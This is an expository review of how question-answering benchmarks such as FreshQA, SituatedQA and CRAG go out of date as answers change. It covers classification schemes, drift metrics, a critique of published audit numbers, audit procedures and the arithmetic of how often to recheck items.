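| CRAG, Yang and colleagues | over seconds; no more than daily; no more than yearly; never |
| RecencyQA | twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never" |

FreshQA has a fourth category for questions with a false premise, and its test set began with 125 questions in each category. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, because people have to update the answers. CRAG can include questions whose answers change faster because it saves the evidence along with the question. By Yang and colleagues' count, the answers to 10 percent of its questions change over seconds, 13 percent at most daily, 23 percent at most yearly and 54 percent never. The shares vary widely by subject. In finance, 42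 percent of the questions are in the fastest class, while 76 percent of the questions about films have answers that never change.

FreshQA and CRAG define "fast-changing" differently. FreshQA uses the label for the most recent winner of the Spiel des Jahres, an annual German prize for board games, while CRAG lists last year's Grammy winner as "slow-changing", even though both answers change once a year. CRAG's "fast-changing" questions include the times of tonight's basketball games, so the two benchmarks' scores on "fast-changing" questions are not directly comparable.

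How often an answer changes also doesn't show how old the current answer is. Lauriola gives the example of the latest iPhone, which changes about once a year. On 8 September 2024 a system could answer correctly from year-old information, but two days later it needed information from that week. Lauriola therefore also records the age of the current answer and when it will expire. Some expiry dates are known in advance, as with the winner of the World Cup, which holds until the next tournament. Others depend on unpredictable events, such as hurricanes. A known expiry date is the most useful label for a builder, who can schedule an update for that date.

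Language models do not yet seem reliable at assigning expiry dates to answers. In Lauriola's results for FreshQA, the model marked 51 percent of the questions as having stable answers but only 3 percent as having no expiry. Some stable answers might change in the distant future, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

### Questions that change at different speeds

Some questions have answers that change faster at some times than at others. The answer to "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" can change every hour during the Games and then stays the same for years. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, call such questions non-stationary. Their dataset, RecencyQA, has 4,031 questions, each labeled with one of twelve classes for how quickly its answer changes and with whether that speed depends on circumstances.

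Piryani and colleagues began with 4,891 questions. Some came from FreshQA, SituatedQA and another dataset of questions about the present, and the language model Llama 3.3 wrote others from descriptions of events. The same model then assigned each question a speed class 13 times, and the most frequent class became the label. Thirteen runs guarantee only that one of the twelve classes comes up at least twice, although the researchers chose that number to guarantee a majority.

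Three other models voted on whether each question was non-stationary, meaning that how fast its answer changes depends on circumstances. Piryani and colleagues compared this vote with the 13 runs. They labelled a question non-stationary if the runs had put it in more than one class, even when the vote went the other way. They dropped a question if all the runs agreed but the vote was for non-stationary. This left 2,910 stationary questions and 1,121 non-stationary ones.

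The rule may label too many questions in the dataset non-stationary. Llama 3.3 may give a question different classes because the speed of change really varies, or because the model's choice between "a few years" and "many years" is uncertain. The rule labels the question non-stationary in both cases.

Six graduate students checked 240 questions, with three students per question. Each question came with a short description of circumstances, such as whether the Games are under way. The majority answer matched the dataset's speed class in 76 percent of cases and was within one class in 81 percent. On whether the speed varies, the students agreed with the dataset in 78 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing, because the sample was balanced.

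Piryani and colleagues then tested six openly available models on the speed classes, without any description of circumstances. Google's Gemma 3 27B, given a few examples, scored highest at 52 percent, and 79 percent of its answers were at most one class away from the label. Since the labels come from Llama 3.3, these scores partly measure how often two models agree. A builder can still use such a model to separate items that need checking monthly from those that need it every few years, but it isn't reliable enough for finer distinctions.

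The models adjusted poorly to circumstances. In another test, Gemma was given the same question with two different descriptions that call for different speed classes. It was right in 47 percent of cases for one description and 45 percent for the other, but it got both right in only 15 percent, compared with about 21 percent if the two answers were independent. Apparently Gemma often gave the same class whatever the description contained. For a non-stationary question, it is safer to have a person write a rule, such as "check daily during the Games, otherwise when the next Games begin".

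### Predicting how long an answer will last

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, estimate how long each answer will stay correct. A program turns the question and its answer into a statement, such as "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens." It then adds the word "lasting" and two blanks, and a small BERT model fills in the duration. One version predicts a single number, and another gives a probability for each of 13 durations.

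The training data needed no new human labels. One source was TimeQA, a dataset built from facts with start and end dates in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The other was a collection of news sentences that mention a duration, such as one saying that a goalkeeper has signed a 12-month contract. The predicted duration was within three years of the real one for 65 percent of the time-dependent facts in SituatedQA. Always guessing the average duration came that close for only 11 percent. The mean error was still about eight years, probably because predictions for a few very long-lasting facts can be off by decades.

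The probabilities lead directly to an estimate of whether an answer has expired. If *d* is the lifetime of the answer and *m* is the time since it was known to be true, then

*P*(expired) = *P*(*d* ≤ *m*),

which is the sum of the probabilities of all durations up to *m*. In one of Zhang and Choi's examples, three years have passed. The probability of expiry is 5 percent for the world's tallest building and 90 percent for the singer of the anthem at the Super Bowl. They multiply a system's confidence in its answer by the probability that the answer still holds, so 90 percent confidence about the building becomes about 85 percent, and 80 percent confidence about the singer becomes 8 percent.

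The experiment used 322 questions, with systems trained on data from 2018 and answers from 2021. About half of the answers had changed. For a model that answers from memory, using the predictions reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.27 to 0.13. In another test, the system searched only when the answer had probably expired, and otherwise answered from memory. It searched for 46 percent of the questions and answered 20.5 percent correctly, slightly more than the 19.6 percent for a system that always searched. Both accuracies are very low by current standards, but the experiment shows that the predictions identify many of the answers that need to be checked again.

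A benchmark's builder could use the same numbers to rank items for review. The builder calculates the probability that each time-dependent item's answer has expired since it was last checked, then reviews the items with the highest probabilities first. The sum of the probabilities for the first 100 items is the number of expired answers to expect among them. If the actual number is very different, the predictions need adjusting. Zhang and Choi did not test this use, although in 2021 they had suggested using their classifier to find benchmark items that need re-annotation.

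Their method leaves out how old the answer already was. Suppose that the leaders of a country serve fixed terms of four years, and that A had served three of them when the builder last checked. Eighteen months later, a predicted lifetime of four years seems to leave plenty of time, but A's term has ended. Zhang and Choi acknowledge this gap. Writing *F*(*x*) for the probability that a lifetime is at most *x*, and *s* for the age of the answer at the last check, standard probability theory gives the corrected estimate:

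*P*(expired) = [*F*(*s* + *m*) − *F*(*s*)] / [1 − *F*(*s*)].

To use it, the builder has to store the date on which each answer became true, as SituatedQA's answer timelines do.

### Cases that are hard to sort

Events without a schedule are difficult for any of these methods. One question in SituatedQA asks when a volcano last erupted in Iceland. The gold answer from 2018 was 2010, but by 2021 the correct answer was March 2021. Zhang and Choi's model predicted a lifetime of ten years, compared with seven in their data. Anyone who trusted every answer until its predicted lifetime ended would still have trusted the 2018 answer in 2021. If eruptions occur at random, on average once every ten years, the probability of one within three years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 percent. That is enough to put the question fairly high on a review list, and it suggests why the version with probabilities adjusted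 confidence better than the version with a single number.

Records are similar. FreshQA includes a question about which team holds the record for the largest deficit overcome to win an NFL game. A team will probably break that record eventually, but nobody knows when, except that it can't happen between seasons. Records can also start to fall more often. Zhang and Choi mention the world's tallest building, which changes more frequently as technology advances, so how long past records lasted is a poor guide to how long future ones will last.

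Words like "last" and "latest" don't reliably identify questions whose answers change. Lauriola contrasts "When did it last rain?" with "Who was the last Tsar of Russia?", which has a permanent answer. "Average salary in HK" contains no word about time, yet it asks about the present. Questions about the "next" event need particular care because their answers go out of date once the event takes place. Pletenev and colleagues found "what city is the next winter olympics in" in Natural Questions with the gold answer Beijing, and gave Milan as the correct answer in 2025. That answer is now out of date too, because the Milan Games took place in February 2026.

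The answers to some questions eventually stop changing. For example, the number of episodes of a television series grows while the series is running and is fixed once it ends. Zhang and Choi's model predicted that the number of episodes of *Touching Evil* would change after a year, although the show had ended. A benchmark builder can take such questions off the review list, but only after checking that nobody has revived the series.

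People disagree most about how to classify questions whose answers rarely change. Zhang and Choi cite the capital of Kazakhstan as a question that even people can't sort without knowing the country's history. The capital moved in 1997, and its name changed from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and back in 2022. In *Shared Doubt* (2026), a language model removes time-sensitive questions from a multilingual question set, and its instructions list the capital of Argentina as not time-sensitive. Both choices are reasonable, because almost any answer could change over a long enough period. Lauriola solves this by defining time sensitivity for a chosen period, much as the raters for FACTS Search looked five years ahead. Capitals can then count as stable, and checking them all once a year would catch the exceptions with little effort.

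False premises can also become true. FreshQA asks how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse. When Vu and colleagues wrote the question, Musk had no spouse, so the correct response was to say so. If he marries again, the question will have an answer that changes constantly, and Vu and colleagues would move it to the fast-changing category. FreshQA also asks when Lionel Messi won his second World Cup, which had not happened when the question was written.

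A question's premise can also become false over time. "How much longer will Brittney Griner spend in the Russian prison?" made sense until the basketball player's release in December 2022 and has had a false premise ever since. Pletenev and colleagues found a question in an older dataset about where Karin Stoltenberg's husband works, with the gold answer "United Nations", but he has since died.

Most sorting methods ignore questions with false premises. SituatedQA leaves them out, and RecencyQA took only the questions with true premises from FreshQA. FreshQA stores an expected review date for every question, including those with false premises. A benchmark builder could also note the event that would make the premise true or false, such as a wedding or a release from prison, so that reviewers know what to look for.

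## Measuring how far a benchmark has gone out of date

Flagging the time-dependent questions shows which gold answers could have expired. Finding out how many have expired requires looking up the current answers and comparing them with the gold answers. Jiang and colleagues did this for five well-known benchmarks in July 2025, mostly with software, and measured how outdated gold answers affected the scores of eight language models from 2023 and 2024. Their measures are useful for any audit, but some of their published numbers are inconsistent with each other.

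### How the audit worked

Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, first labelled every question three times as time-sensitive or stable, and the majority label was used. People checked 150 of the labels. The reported scores imply that 75 of these questions were time-sensitive, and that the model flagged all of them along with 15 of the 75 stable ones. At these rates, it would have flagged at least a fifth of the questions in every benchmark. It flagged less than a fifth of each, so the 150 questions were probably harder to classify than most.

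On 18 and 19 July, a program then searched the web for current answers. It searched Wikipedia first, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini extracted the answer from the text, but this worked for only 22.3 percent of the questions. For the others, Qwen2.5-14B split the question into smaller ones and searched Google up to 15 times, stopping earlier if it rated the evidence sufficient. Running the search for the 798 time-sensitive items in Natural Questions cost $49.53, or about six cents each.

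Finally, a language model compared the gold answer, the current answer and the tested model's answer in pairs to judge whether both answers in each pair stated the same fact. Its judgments were 97 percent accurate in a human check.

### The three measures

For each of the *n* time-sensitive items, let *g* be the gold answer, *c* the current answer from the web and *m* the tested model's answer.

The Dataset Drift Score is the share of items whose gold answer differs from the current one:

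drift = (number of items with *g* ≠ *c*) / *n*.

The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share on which the model gives the current answer and loses the point because the key has a different one:

misleading rate = (number of items with *m* = *c* and *m* ≠ *g*) / *n*.

The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's accuracy against the current answers minus its accuracy against the old key:

gap = (number of items with *m* = *c*) / *n* − (number of items with *m* = *g*) / *n*.

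Items on which the model matches both answers appear in both terms of the gap and cancel out. What remains is the misleading rate minus the share of items on which the model matches only the old key. The published percentages for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions correspond to these numbers of items:

| | Matches the old key | Does not match the old key |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the current answer | 103 | 192 |
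| Does not match the current answer | 88 | 415 |

The misleading rate is 192 / 798 = 24.06 percent, and the model matched only the old key on 88 / 798 = 11.03 percent, so the gap is about 13 percentage points. The gap can be near zero even when the key is out of date, because a model can lose as many points for current answers as it gains for outdated ones.

### From the time-sensitive items to the whole score

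All three measures are shares of the time-sensitive items only. In the public reviews of Jiang and colleagues' paper, an anonymous reviewer multiplied each drift score by the share of questions that are time-sensitive to get the outdated share of the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | Time-sensitive, % | Drift, % of time-sensitive | Outdated, % of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 11,313 | 2.22 | 37.05 | 0.8 |
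| BoolQ (2019) | 3,270 | 13.76 | 63.78 | 8.8 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 7,830 | 10.19 | 24.19 | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 817 | 19.58 | 36.88 | 7.2 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 2,475 | 11.15 | 28.26 | 3.2 |

Another reviewer missed this distinction and summarized the result as up to 63.8 percent of the benchmarks containing outdated information. Jiang and colleagues replied to the first reviewer that the multiplied figures understate the bias, because only time-sensitive items can be affected. That supports reporting the larger numbers for a test made up of time-sensitive questions, but the first reviewer's calculation is the relevant one for a single score on all of Natural Questions.

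The effect of the misleading rate on the total score also scales with the share of time-sensitive items. If 16.5 percent of the items are time-sensitive, a rate of 24.06 percent lowers the model's total score by 0.2406 × 16.5 ≈ 4 points. If the share is 10.19 percent, as Jiang and colleagues found in Natural Questions, the score falls by about 2.5 points.

A current answer key wouldn't raise the score by that much, because the model would also lose the points it had earned with outdated answers. The net change is the gap multiplied by the time-sensitive share. For GPT-4o-mini, the gain is 1.3 points with the 10.19 percent share, or 2.2 points with 16.5 percent. Jiang and colleagues define two adjusted accuracies, one that adds the misleading rate and another that adds the gap, each multiplied by the time-sensitive share. Only the second estimates the score under a current key.

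The gap also affects comparisons between models. Meta's Llama-3-8B had a gap of −4.0 on Natural Questions, so a current key would lower its total score by 0.4 points. GPT-4o-mini's lead over it is therefore about 1.7 points too small under the old key. That difference could matter when two systems have close scores, but it is much smaller than one would expect from the drift scores.

The gap is harder to interpret when a benchmark supplies documents. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage, which the models were not given in the results so far. With the passage, GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 4.4 to −14.9, and that of Ministral-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, fell from 4.9 to −15.8. Jiang and colleagues treat this as outdated text misleading the models. But BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that answers from the passage is doing the task as intended, and an auditor should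 judge its answers as of the passage's date.

### Checking the published numbers

If a model's answer matches the current answer but not the gold answer, those two answers must differ. The same is true if it matches only the gold answer. So if the matching is consistent,

misleading rate + share matching only the old key ≤ drift.

For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the left side is 35.1 percent and the drift is 24.19 percent. The misleading rate alone almost equals the drift. Taken literally, these figures mean that the model gave the current answer to 192 of the 193 questions whose answers had changed, but matched the key on only 103 of the 605 whose answers had not. A model is unlikely to know 99 percent of the changed answers but only 17 percent of the unchanged ones.

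Inconsistent matching explains some of this. For example, the judge might accept "51 million" and "51.4 million" as the same population, and "51.4 million" and "51.7 million" too, but reject "51 million" and "51.7 million". But at least 87 items, or 11 percent, break the rule, which is more than an error rate of 3 percent per comparison would explain. With three comparisons per item, those errors would affect at most about 9 percent of the items, and many of them would not break the rule.

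By contrast, BoolQ's drift figure of 63.78 percent is too high. Its answers are all yes or no, so that figure would mean that almost two-thirds of the time-sensitive answers had reversed since 2019. But GPT-4o-mini's answer matched both the key and the current answer on 273 of the 450 items, so at most 39 percent could have changed. The yes/no format also allows a closer estimate, because when the key and the current answer differ, any yes or no matches exactly one of them. The drift should therefore equal the sum on the left side of the inequality, which is 26 to 30 percent for all eight models in the published results. On that basis, about 4 percent of BoolQ as a whole is outdated, less than half the share in the table.

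Both doubtful drift scores match, to two decimals, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against the current answers, which is 24.19 percent on Natural Questions and 63.78 percent on BoolQ. The other three drift scores have no such match. This may be a copying error, although that can't be confirmed from the paper alone. It is safer not to quote the two scores as measurements until somebody recomputes them from the released code.

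Jiang and colleagues also conclude that older benchmarks have drifted more. Five benchmarks are a small sample for such a trend, and even the published scores don't follow it well. Natural Questions has the lowest drift, although it dates from 2019 and SelfAware from 2023.

### Errors that look like drift

People checked the current answers for 105 questions and judged 89.52 percent, or 94, to be accurate. Most of the other 11 would count as drift, because a wrong "current" answer usually differs from the gold answer whether or not anything has changed. Suppose that 15 percent of the answers have really changed and that the search gets 10.5 percent wrong. The measured drift is then

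0.15 + 0.85 × 0.105 ≈ 0.24.

So more than a third of the apparent drift would come from the search. With only 105 answers checked, the true error rate could range from about 6 to 18 percent, and the measured drift from 20 to 30 percent.

A search can also hide real drift by returning an old page that agrees with the expired gold answer. The instructions to Qwen2.5-14B made this more likely by requiring it to accept evidence that was "not the most recent" and to reject old evidence only if it was more than a decade out of date without mentioning it. The two kinds of error move the drift score in opposite directions, so an auditor can't correct it simply by subtracting the search's error rate.

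A gold answer that was wrong or doubtful from the start also looks like drift. In their reply to the first reviewer, Jiang and colleagues cited the BoolQ question of whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The gold answer is yes, and they call the passage outdated because viewers can now watch free with adverts or pay to avoid them. But the passage they quote already describes a paid version without adverts, ITV Hub+, and doesn't say that the ordinary service costs money. The gold answer was probably already bad in 2019.

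Using the same models to find the answers and to take the test adds another risk. GPT-4o-mini extracted about a fifth of the current answers, Qwen2.5-14B helped produce the rest, and both were among the eight tested models. If a model misreads a page or fills in missing information from memory, it may repeat the mistake in the test and get credit for a "current" answer. The gap was positive in all 15 results for GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen models, but in only 8 of 20 for the four Llama models. Shared errors can't fully explain the positive gaps, since Ministral-8B had no part in the search and its gap was also positive on all five benchmarks.

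The reviewers objected that every stage relied on language models with limited human checking. Jiang and colleagues answered that people had checked samples from each stage. Those checks are useful, but they don't test the final result. A better test would be to sample the items counted as outdated and check whether each gold answer used to be right and is now wrong.

### Scoring stable and updated questions separately

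Once an auditor knows which answers have changed, they can score a system separately on the changed and unchanged questions. Zhang and Choi did this in their 2021 comparison of old and new Wikipedia snapshots, with 267 stable questions and 209 updated ones. They tested the retrieval system and a model that answers from memory, and they trained both further on newer answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with totals calculated from the two groups.

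| System | Stable | Updated | All 476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, corpus from December 2018 | 27.3 | 7.2 | 18.5 |
| Retrieval, corpus from February 2021 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 20.0 |
| Retrieval, corpus from February 2021, retrained | 28.1 | 17.2 | 23.3 |
| Memory only | 28.8 | 5.3 | 18.5 |
| Memory only, retrained | 28.1 | 6.7 | 18.7 |

The new corpus raised the retrieval system's total score slightly, and retraining raised it a bit more. Scoring the updated questions separately shows that nearly all of the improvement was on those questions, and that the system still did much worse on them even with current documents. This weakness would barely affect the total on an ordinary benchmark. If 3 percent of the items had changed, scoring 15 points lower on them would reduce the total by less than half a point.

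These accuracies are dated, and the groups are so small that the rise from 11.5 to 17.2 percent is about 12 more correct answers. The groups also contain different questions, so the updated ones may have been harder. Scoring the 2018 system against the 2018 answers to the updated questions would have helped to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of changed answers, but Zhang and Choi did not report this.

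*ViAdminShift* (Lam and Anh, 2026) has a better control group. It covers Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which reduced 63 provinces to 34, abolished districts and replaced 10,035 local units with 3,321. Its 7,995 items were built from the official tables, and the places that the reform left alone serve as controls. It also stores the earlier answer for nearly every changed item, so a program can tell an outdated answer from other mistakes. Small models answered 73 to 91 percent of the control items correctly, but at most 1 percent of the items where both the province and the local unit had changed. Most of their wrong answers were the old ones. This is much stronger evidence than a low total score, because the models could answer this kind of question when the place had not changed.

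A model can give an outdated answer even when it has the new fact. Lam and Anh identified at least 20 models that had information about the reform. When asked about old addresses without a date, 14 of these gave only the new province for at most 11 percent of questions. Adding a date raised this to as much as 100 percent for some models. An auditor can therefore investigate why a model fails on updated items by asking those items again with a date.

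Models also perform differently on stable and changing facts in other subjects. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on facts that had changed, taken from the update records of two cloud-computing services and the World Health Organization. Performance was up to 31 percent lower than on questions about static facts.

Whether an item counts as updated depends on the model's training cutoff. *EvoWiki* (2024) sorts facts by whether they stayed the same after the cutoff, changed after it, or first appeared after it. An answer that changed in March 2024 is updated for a model with a January 2024 cutoff but stable for one with a June 2024 cutoff. If the benchmark's builder stores the date of each change, anyone can sort the facts again for a new model.

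### Auditing an answer key

The following procedure avoids most of the problems above.

1. Save a snapshot of the answer key and find out when someone last checked the gold answers.
2. Flag the time-dependent questions. Check all of them if possible, along with a random sample of the unflagged ones.
3. Ask two people to look up each answer separately, without seeing the gold answer or each other's work. They record the source, its date and when the answer became true.
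4. Compare the result with the gold answer and label the item as current, outdated, wrong from the start, ambiguous or impossible to verify. "Outdated" requires evidence that the gold answer was once correct.
5. Estimate the outdated share of the whole benchmark and its uncertainty.
6. Mark each system's stored answers against both the old key and the corrected one, separately for stable and updated items.

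Much of step 3 follows an audit in *VersionRAG* (2025), a paper on searching documents that exist in several versions. Two people independently labeled 120 gold answers as correct, wrong, ambiguous or unverifiable, and cited the place in the documents that supported each label. An audit that measures how out of date a benchmark is also has to divide the wrong answers into those that expired and those that were never right, because only the number of expired answers will keep growing.

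The people who settle the labels in step 4 should also look at the systems' answers. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) rechecked a benchmark by pooling the original gold answers with the systems' answers and sorting them into match, debatable and no match. The recheck was needed because some answers marked wrong had turned out to be correct but missing from the key.

A program that looks for the gold answer in a current document can't replace this reading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a check of 200 sets of passages that all contained the text of the gold answer. In eight of them (4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 7 percent), the passages didn't support it as an answer to the question.

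The estimate in step 5 has to give each group of items its proper weight. Take the benchmark of 1,000 questions from the previous section, where the classifier flagged 169 and left 831 unflagged. Suppose people check all 169 and find 50 outdated answers, then check 300 of the unflagged items and find three. The estimated outdated share is

(50 + 831 × 3/300) / 1,000 ≈ 5.8 percent.

People checked every flagged item, so those items add no sampling error. They found three outdated answers among the 300 unflagged items they checked, which gives an exact 95 percent interval of 0.2 to 2.9 percent, or about 2 to 24 of all the unflagged items. The three already found raise the lower limit to three, so the whole benchmark has between 53 and 74 outdated answers, or 5.3 to 7.4 percent. If people had checked only 100 unflagged items and found one outdated answer, the upper limit for the benchmark would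 be about 9.5 percent. Once all the flagged items are checked, any further checking should therefore go to unflagged ones.

Pooling the checked items would give 53 outdated answers in 469, or 11.3 percent, almost twice the weighted estimate. The difference is larger in *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark for the long-term memory of conversational agents. Its first audit deliberately included many items that had failed an automatic check, and only 69 percent of the gold answers in that sample were correct. Reweighting the sample to match the released benchmark raised the figure to about 98 percent.

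A search program can reduce the work of an audit if people confirm every change it flags and check a random sample of the items it marks as unchanged. The program should not use any of the models being tested. The audit also needs repeating, because its result holds only for the date when people looked up the answers.

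## Updating answers by hand

To keep an answer key correct between audits, people have to recheck its questions regularly, and they need a rule for handling the answers they replace. SituatedQA stores old answers with their dates. FreshQA overwrites them, but its maintainers publish each new answer key as a separate dated version.

### Answer timelines

For SituatedQA, Zhang and Choi asked crowdworkers to record the current and previous answers to time-dependent questions from Natural Questions, along with the date or year when each answer began and ended. The workers searched a copy of Wikipedia from 20 February 2021. They could leave the previous answer or a date blank if they had read three articles without finding it.

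In the development and test sets, two workers wrote a timeline for each question, and another worker marked the entries as correct or revised them. These checkers accepted any answer that fitted a plausible reading of the question, yet they marked only 70 percent of the dated answers as correct. Only one worker wrote each training timeline and nobody checked it, so the training timelines probably contain many errors.

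Zhang and Choi then turned the timelines into items, each with a question, a date and the answer for that date. "Start" items use the date when an answer began. "Sampled" items use up to two random dates between an answer's start and end. "Static" items add a random date to a question whose answer doesn't change, so that a date in a question doesn't always mean the answer changes over time.

One question asks who has made the most three-point shots in the NBA, the North American basketball league. Reggie Miller took the record in 1998, and Ray Allen passed Miller in February 2011. That timeline gives items like these:

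| Kind of item | Date | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1998 | Reggie Miller |
| Sampled | 2005 | Reggie Miller |
| Start | 2011 | Ray Allen |
| Sampled | 2014 | Ray Allen |

The 2011 item is flawed because Miller still held the record that January. A builder can avoid this by storing full dates when they are known.

Start items are easier than Sampled ones. Zhang and Choi's best retrieval system in 2021, which received each question with "as of" and the date added, answered 24.9 percent of Start items correctly and 17.2 percent of Sampled ones. A likely reason is that many articles mention the year a record was broken, but few mention who held it three years later.

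### What a stored history allows

Stephen Curry passed Allen in December 2021. If the answer key holds only one answer, the maintainer replaces Allen with Curry, and the key no longer shows that Allen was correct until then. With a timeline, the maintainer adds an end date for Allen and a new entry for Curry. All four items in the table stay true, and anyone can still mark a system's answers from 2020 fairly.

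A timeline, like the old answers stored in ViAdminShift, also lets researchers tell outdated answers from other mistakes. The same 2021 system answered 23.0 percent of all test items correctly for the requested date. When Zhang and Choi also accepted answers that were correct at another date on the timeline, its score rose to 29.7 percent. So in about 190 of the 2,795 items, the system gave an answer that was correct only for another date.

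How long past answers stayed correct also helps a builder estimate when the current one will expire. SituatedQA is of limited use for this because each timeline has only two answers. Its latest entries also have no end date, though the workers could only confirm them up to February 2021. Unless a user treats that month as the end of the dataset's coverage, outdated answers such as "Ray Allen" will count as correct today.

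### How FreshQA's questions were made

Vu and colleagues recruited other researchers to write questions and also paid freelancers two dollars per question. The writers saw examples of the four types: never-changing, slow-changing, fast-changing and false-premise. Some questions need one fact, such as who runs Twitter, and others need several steps. To give the height of the world's tallest building, for example, a system first has to identify the building. With each answer, the writers gave a supporting web page and the year the answer last changed.

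Vu and colleagues checked every question and answer and added other acceptable forms of the answers, such as alternative names and date formats. They left out questions whose answers change more than once a week and gave each remaining question an expected date for its next review. The 600 questions consist of a test set of 500 and a development set of 100, each of which started with equal numbers of the four question types.

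That balance was not meant to be permanent, because a question moves to another type when the world changes. The percentages published in 2023 fit a test set with 126 never-changing and 124 false-premise questions, so one question seems to have moved before the first results. A version from April 2026 apparently had 432 questions with true premises, down from about 450 at the start. Researchers who report scores by type should therefore take both the labels and the answers from the version they name.

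### Strict and relaxed marking

Vu and colleagues mark each response in two ways. Relaxed marking requires only that the main answer be definite and correct. Strict marking also requires every other statement in the response to be true and current. The examples below are from their marking guide.

| Question | Gold answer | Response | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many countries are in the United Nations? | 193 | 193, as of September 2021 | right | wrong |
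| Which footballer was first to score 100 international goals? | Ali Daei | Ali Daei, as of September 2021 | right | right |
| Who is the latest Formula 1 champion? | Max Verstappen | Verstappen, with several false details about his career | right | wrong |
| Is Tesla's share price above $200? | Yes | Yes, it is trading at $120 | wrong | wrong |
| How many times has Jeremy Corbyn been UK prime minister? | Never | Zero | wrong | wrong |

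The first two responses both include a warning that the model's information ends in September 2021. Under strict marking, the warning doesn't count against the answer "Daei", because nobody else can become the first. But the number of UN members could have changed since then, so the response leaves open whether 193 is still correct. "Zero" fails because a response to a false-premise question has to point out the mistake.

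Two of the researchers marked the same 100 answers and agreed on 99 percent under relaxed marking and 96 percent under strict. They also wrote instructions for a model judge, called FreshEval, which agreed with people about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other. The judge receives the question, the acceptable answers and the response, but no documents. Under strict marking, it has to check any additional statements against what it learned in training, which goes out of date. In May 2025, the project page still recommended a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 as the judge. A model like that could reject a true statement about a recent event, so updating the acceptable answers is not enough to keep strict marking current.

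### The results from 2023

Vu and colleagues tested all their systems on 26 April 2023. Without search, models scored between 0.8 and 32.0 percent under strict marking, and none exceeded 15 percent on fast-changing questions. Adding Google results to GPT-4's prompt raised its strict score from 28.6 to 75.6 percent overall, and from 12.0 to 59.2 percent on fast-changing questions.

Those results are now out of date. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 49 FreshQA questions whose answers change quickly and take several steps to work out. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using the company's own search tool, answered 42 (85.7 percent) correctly. Hu and colleagues also told the models which year each question was about, so the comparison with 2023 is rough.

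### FreshQA's releases

Vu and colleagues publish the dataset on the FreshLLMs project page. In an early copy of the page, they announced an update for 6 December 2023 and promised more "weekly or upon request". The list of dated versions begins on 26 February 2024. A copy of the page from 6 May 2025, held by the open-source project index ecosyste.ms, lists 54 versions.

For most of 2024, the maintainers kept to their schedule. They released 41 versions by 18 December, about one every seven and a half days and never more than two weeks apart. The next version came 47 days later, on 3 February 2025. Releases were then roughly weekly again until 6 May, when the maintainers announced on the page that the next one would come on 13 May.

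*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a FreshQA snapshot dated 21 April 2026, which suggests that the updates continued after May 2025. This single date does not show whether they stayed weekly or have continued since.

Because the old versions remain available, anyone can compare them to reconstruct part of an answer's history. The comparison shows when the maintainers changed the answer, which can be later than when it changed in the world. A change in January 2025 can be dated only to within a window of almost seven weeks.

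### A Chinese counterpart

CDQA applies FreshQA's approach to Chinese. In *Let LLMs Take on the Latest Challenges!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) used one language model to pick out names and other short phrases from recent news, and GPT-4 to write questions with those phrases as answers. People accepted 44.6 percent of the questions and revised 53.1 percent of those, so they kept only about a fifth of the drafts unchanged. Including some questions written by people, the dataset has 1,339, each labeled as fast-changing, slow-changing or never-changing.

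Xu and colleagues removed every question with more than one valid answer so that a reviewer making an update has only one name or number to replace. However, this excludes questions whose list of answers grows over time, such as which vaccines a country has approved, and answers often go out of date in this way.

Two annotators who labeled how quickly answers change agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.87) but less well with the researchers (0.59 and 0.68). They seem to have shared an understanding of the labels that differed from the researchers', which measuring only their agreement with each other would not have revealed. If such labels determine how often someone checks an answer, a benchmark builder should compare them with a few hundred carefully chosen labels as well as with each other.

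CDQA's main score is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the response, counting only questions the system tries to answer. This works badly for answers that change, because a response that names A as the current leader and B as a rival gets full marks when the gold answer is B. In 2024, Xu and colleagues promised regular updates but did not set an interval.

### How often to check

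Standard probability theory gives an estimate of how many answers are out of date under a given schedule. Suppose changes arrive at random, with a mean interval *m*, and someone checks each item every *D*. The probability that an answer has changed by time *x* after its last check is

1 − e^(−*x*/*m*).

At a random moment, *x* can be anything from 0 to *D*. Averaging over that range gives the share of items that are out of date:

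stale share = (1/*D*) ∫₀^*D* (1 − e^(−*x*/*m*)) d*x* = 1 − (1 − e^(−*D*/*m*)) / (*D*/*m*).

The table shows the result in percent.

| Mean interval between changes | Weekly checks | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 15 | 37 | 75 |
| 1 year | 1 | 4 | 12 | 37 |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 9 |

These are averages, and the share of expired answers is higher just before a check. If answers change once a year on average and are checked quarterly, the share rises from zero after one check to 22 percent just before the next. By the end of FreshQA's 47-day gap, about 12 percent of such answers would have expired.

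When the time between checks, *D*, is much shorter than the average time an answer stays correct, *m*, the share of answers that are out of date is roughly *D*/(2*m*). To keep that share at 2 percent, a builder has to check each item at intervals of about 4 percent of *m*. Answers that last a year on average need checking every two weeks, and those that last five years need checking every ten weeks.

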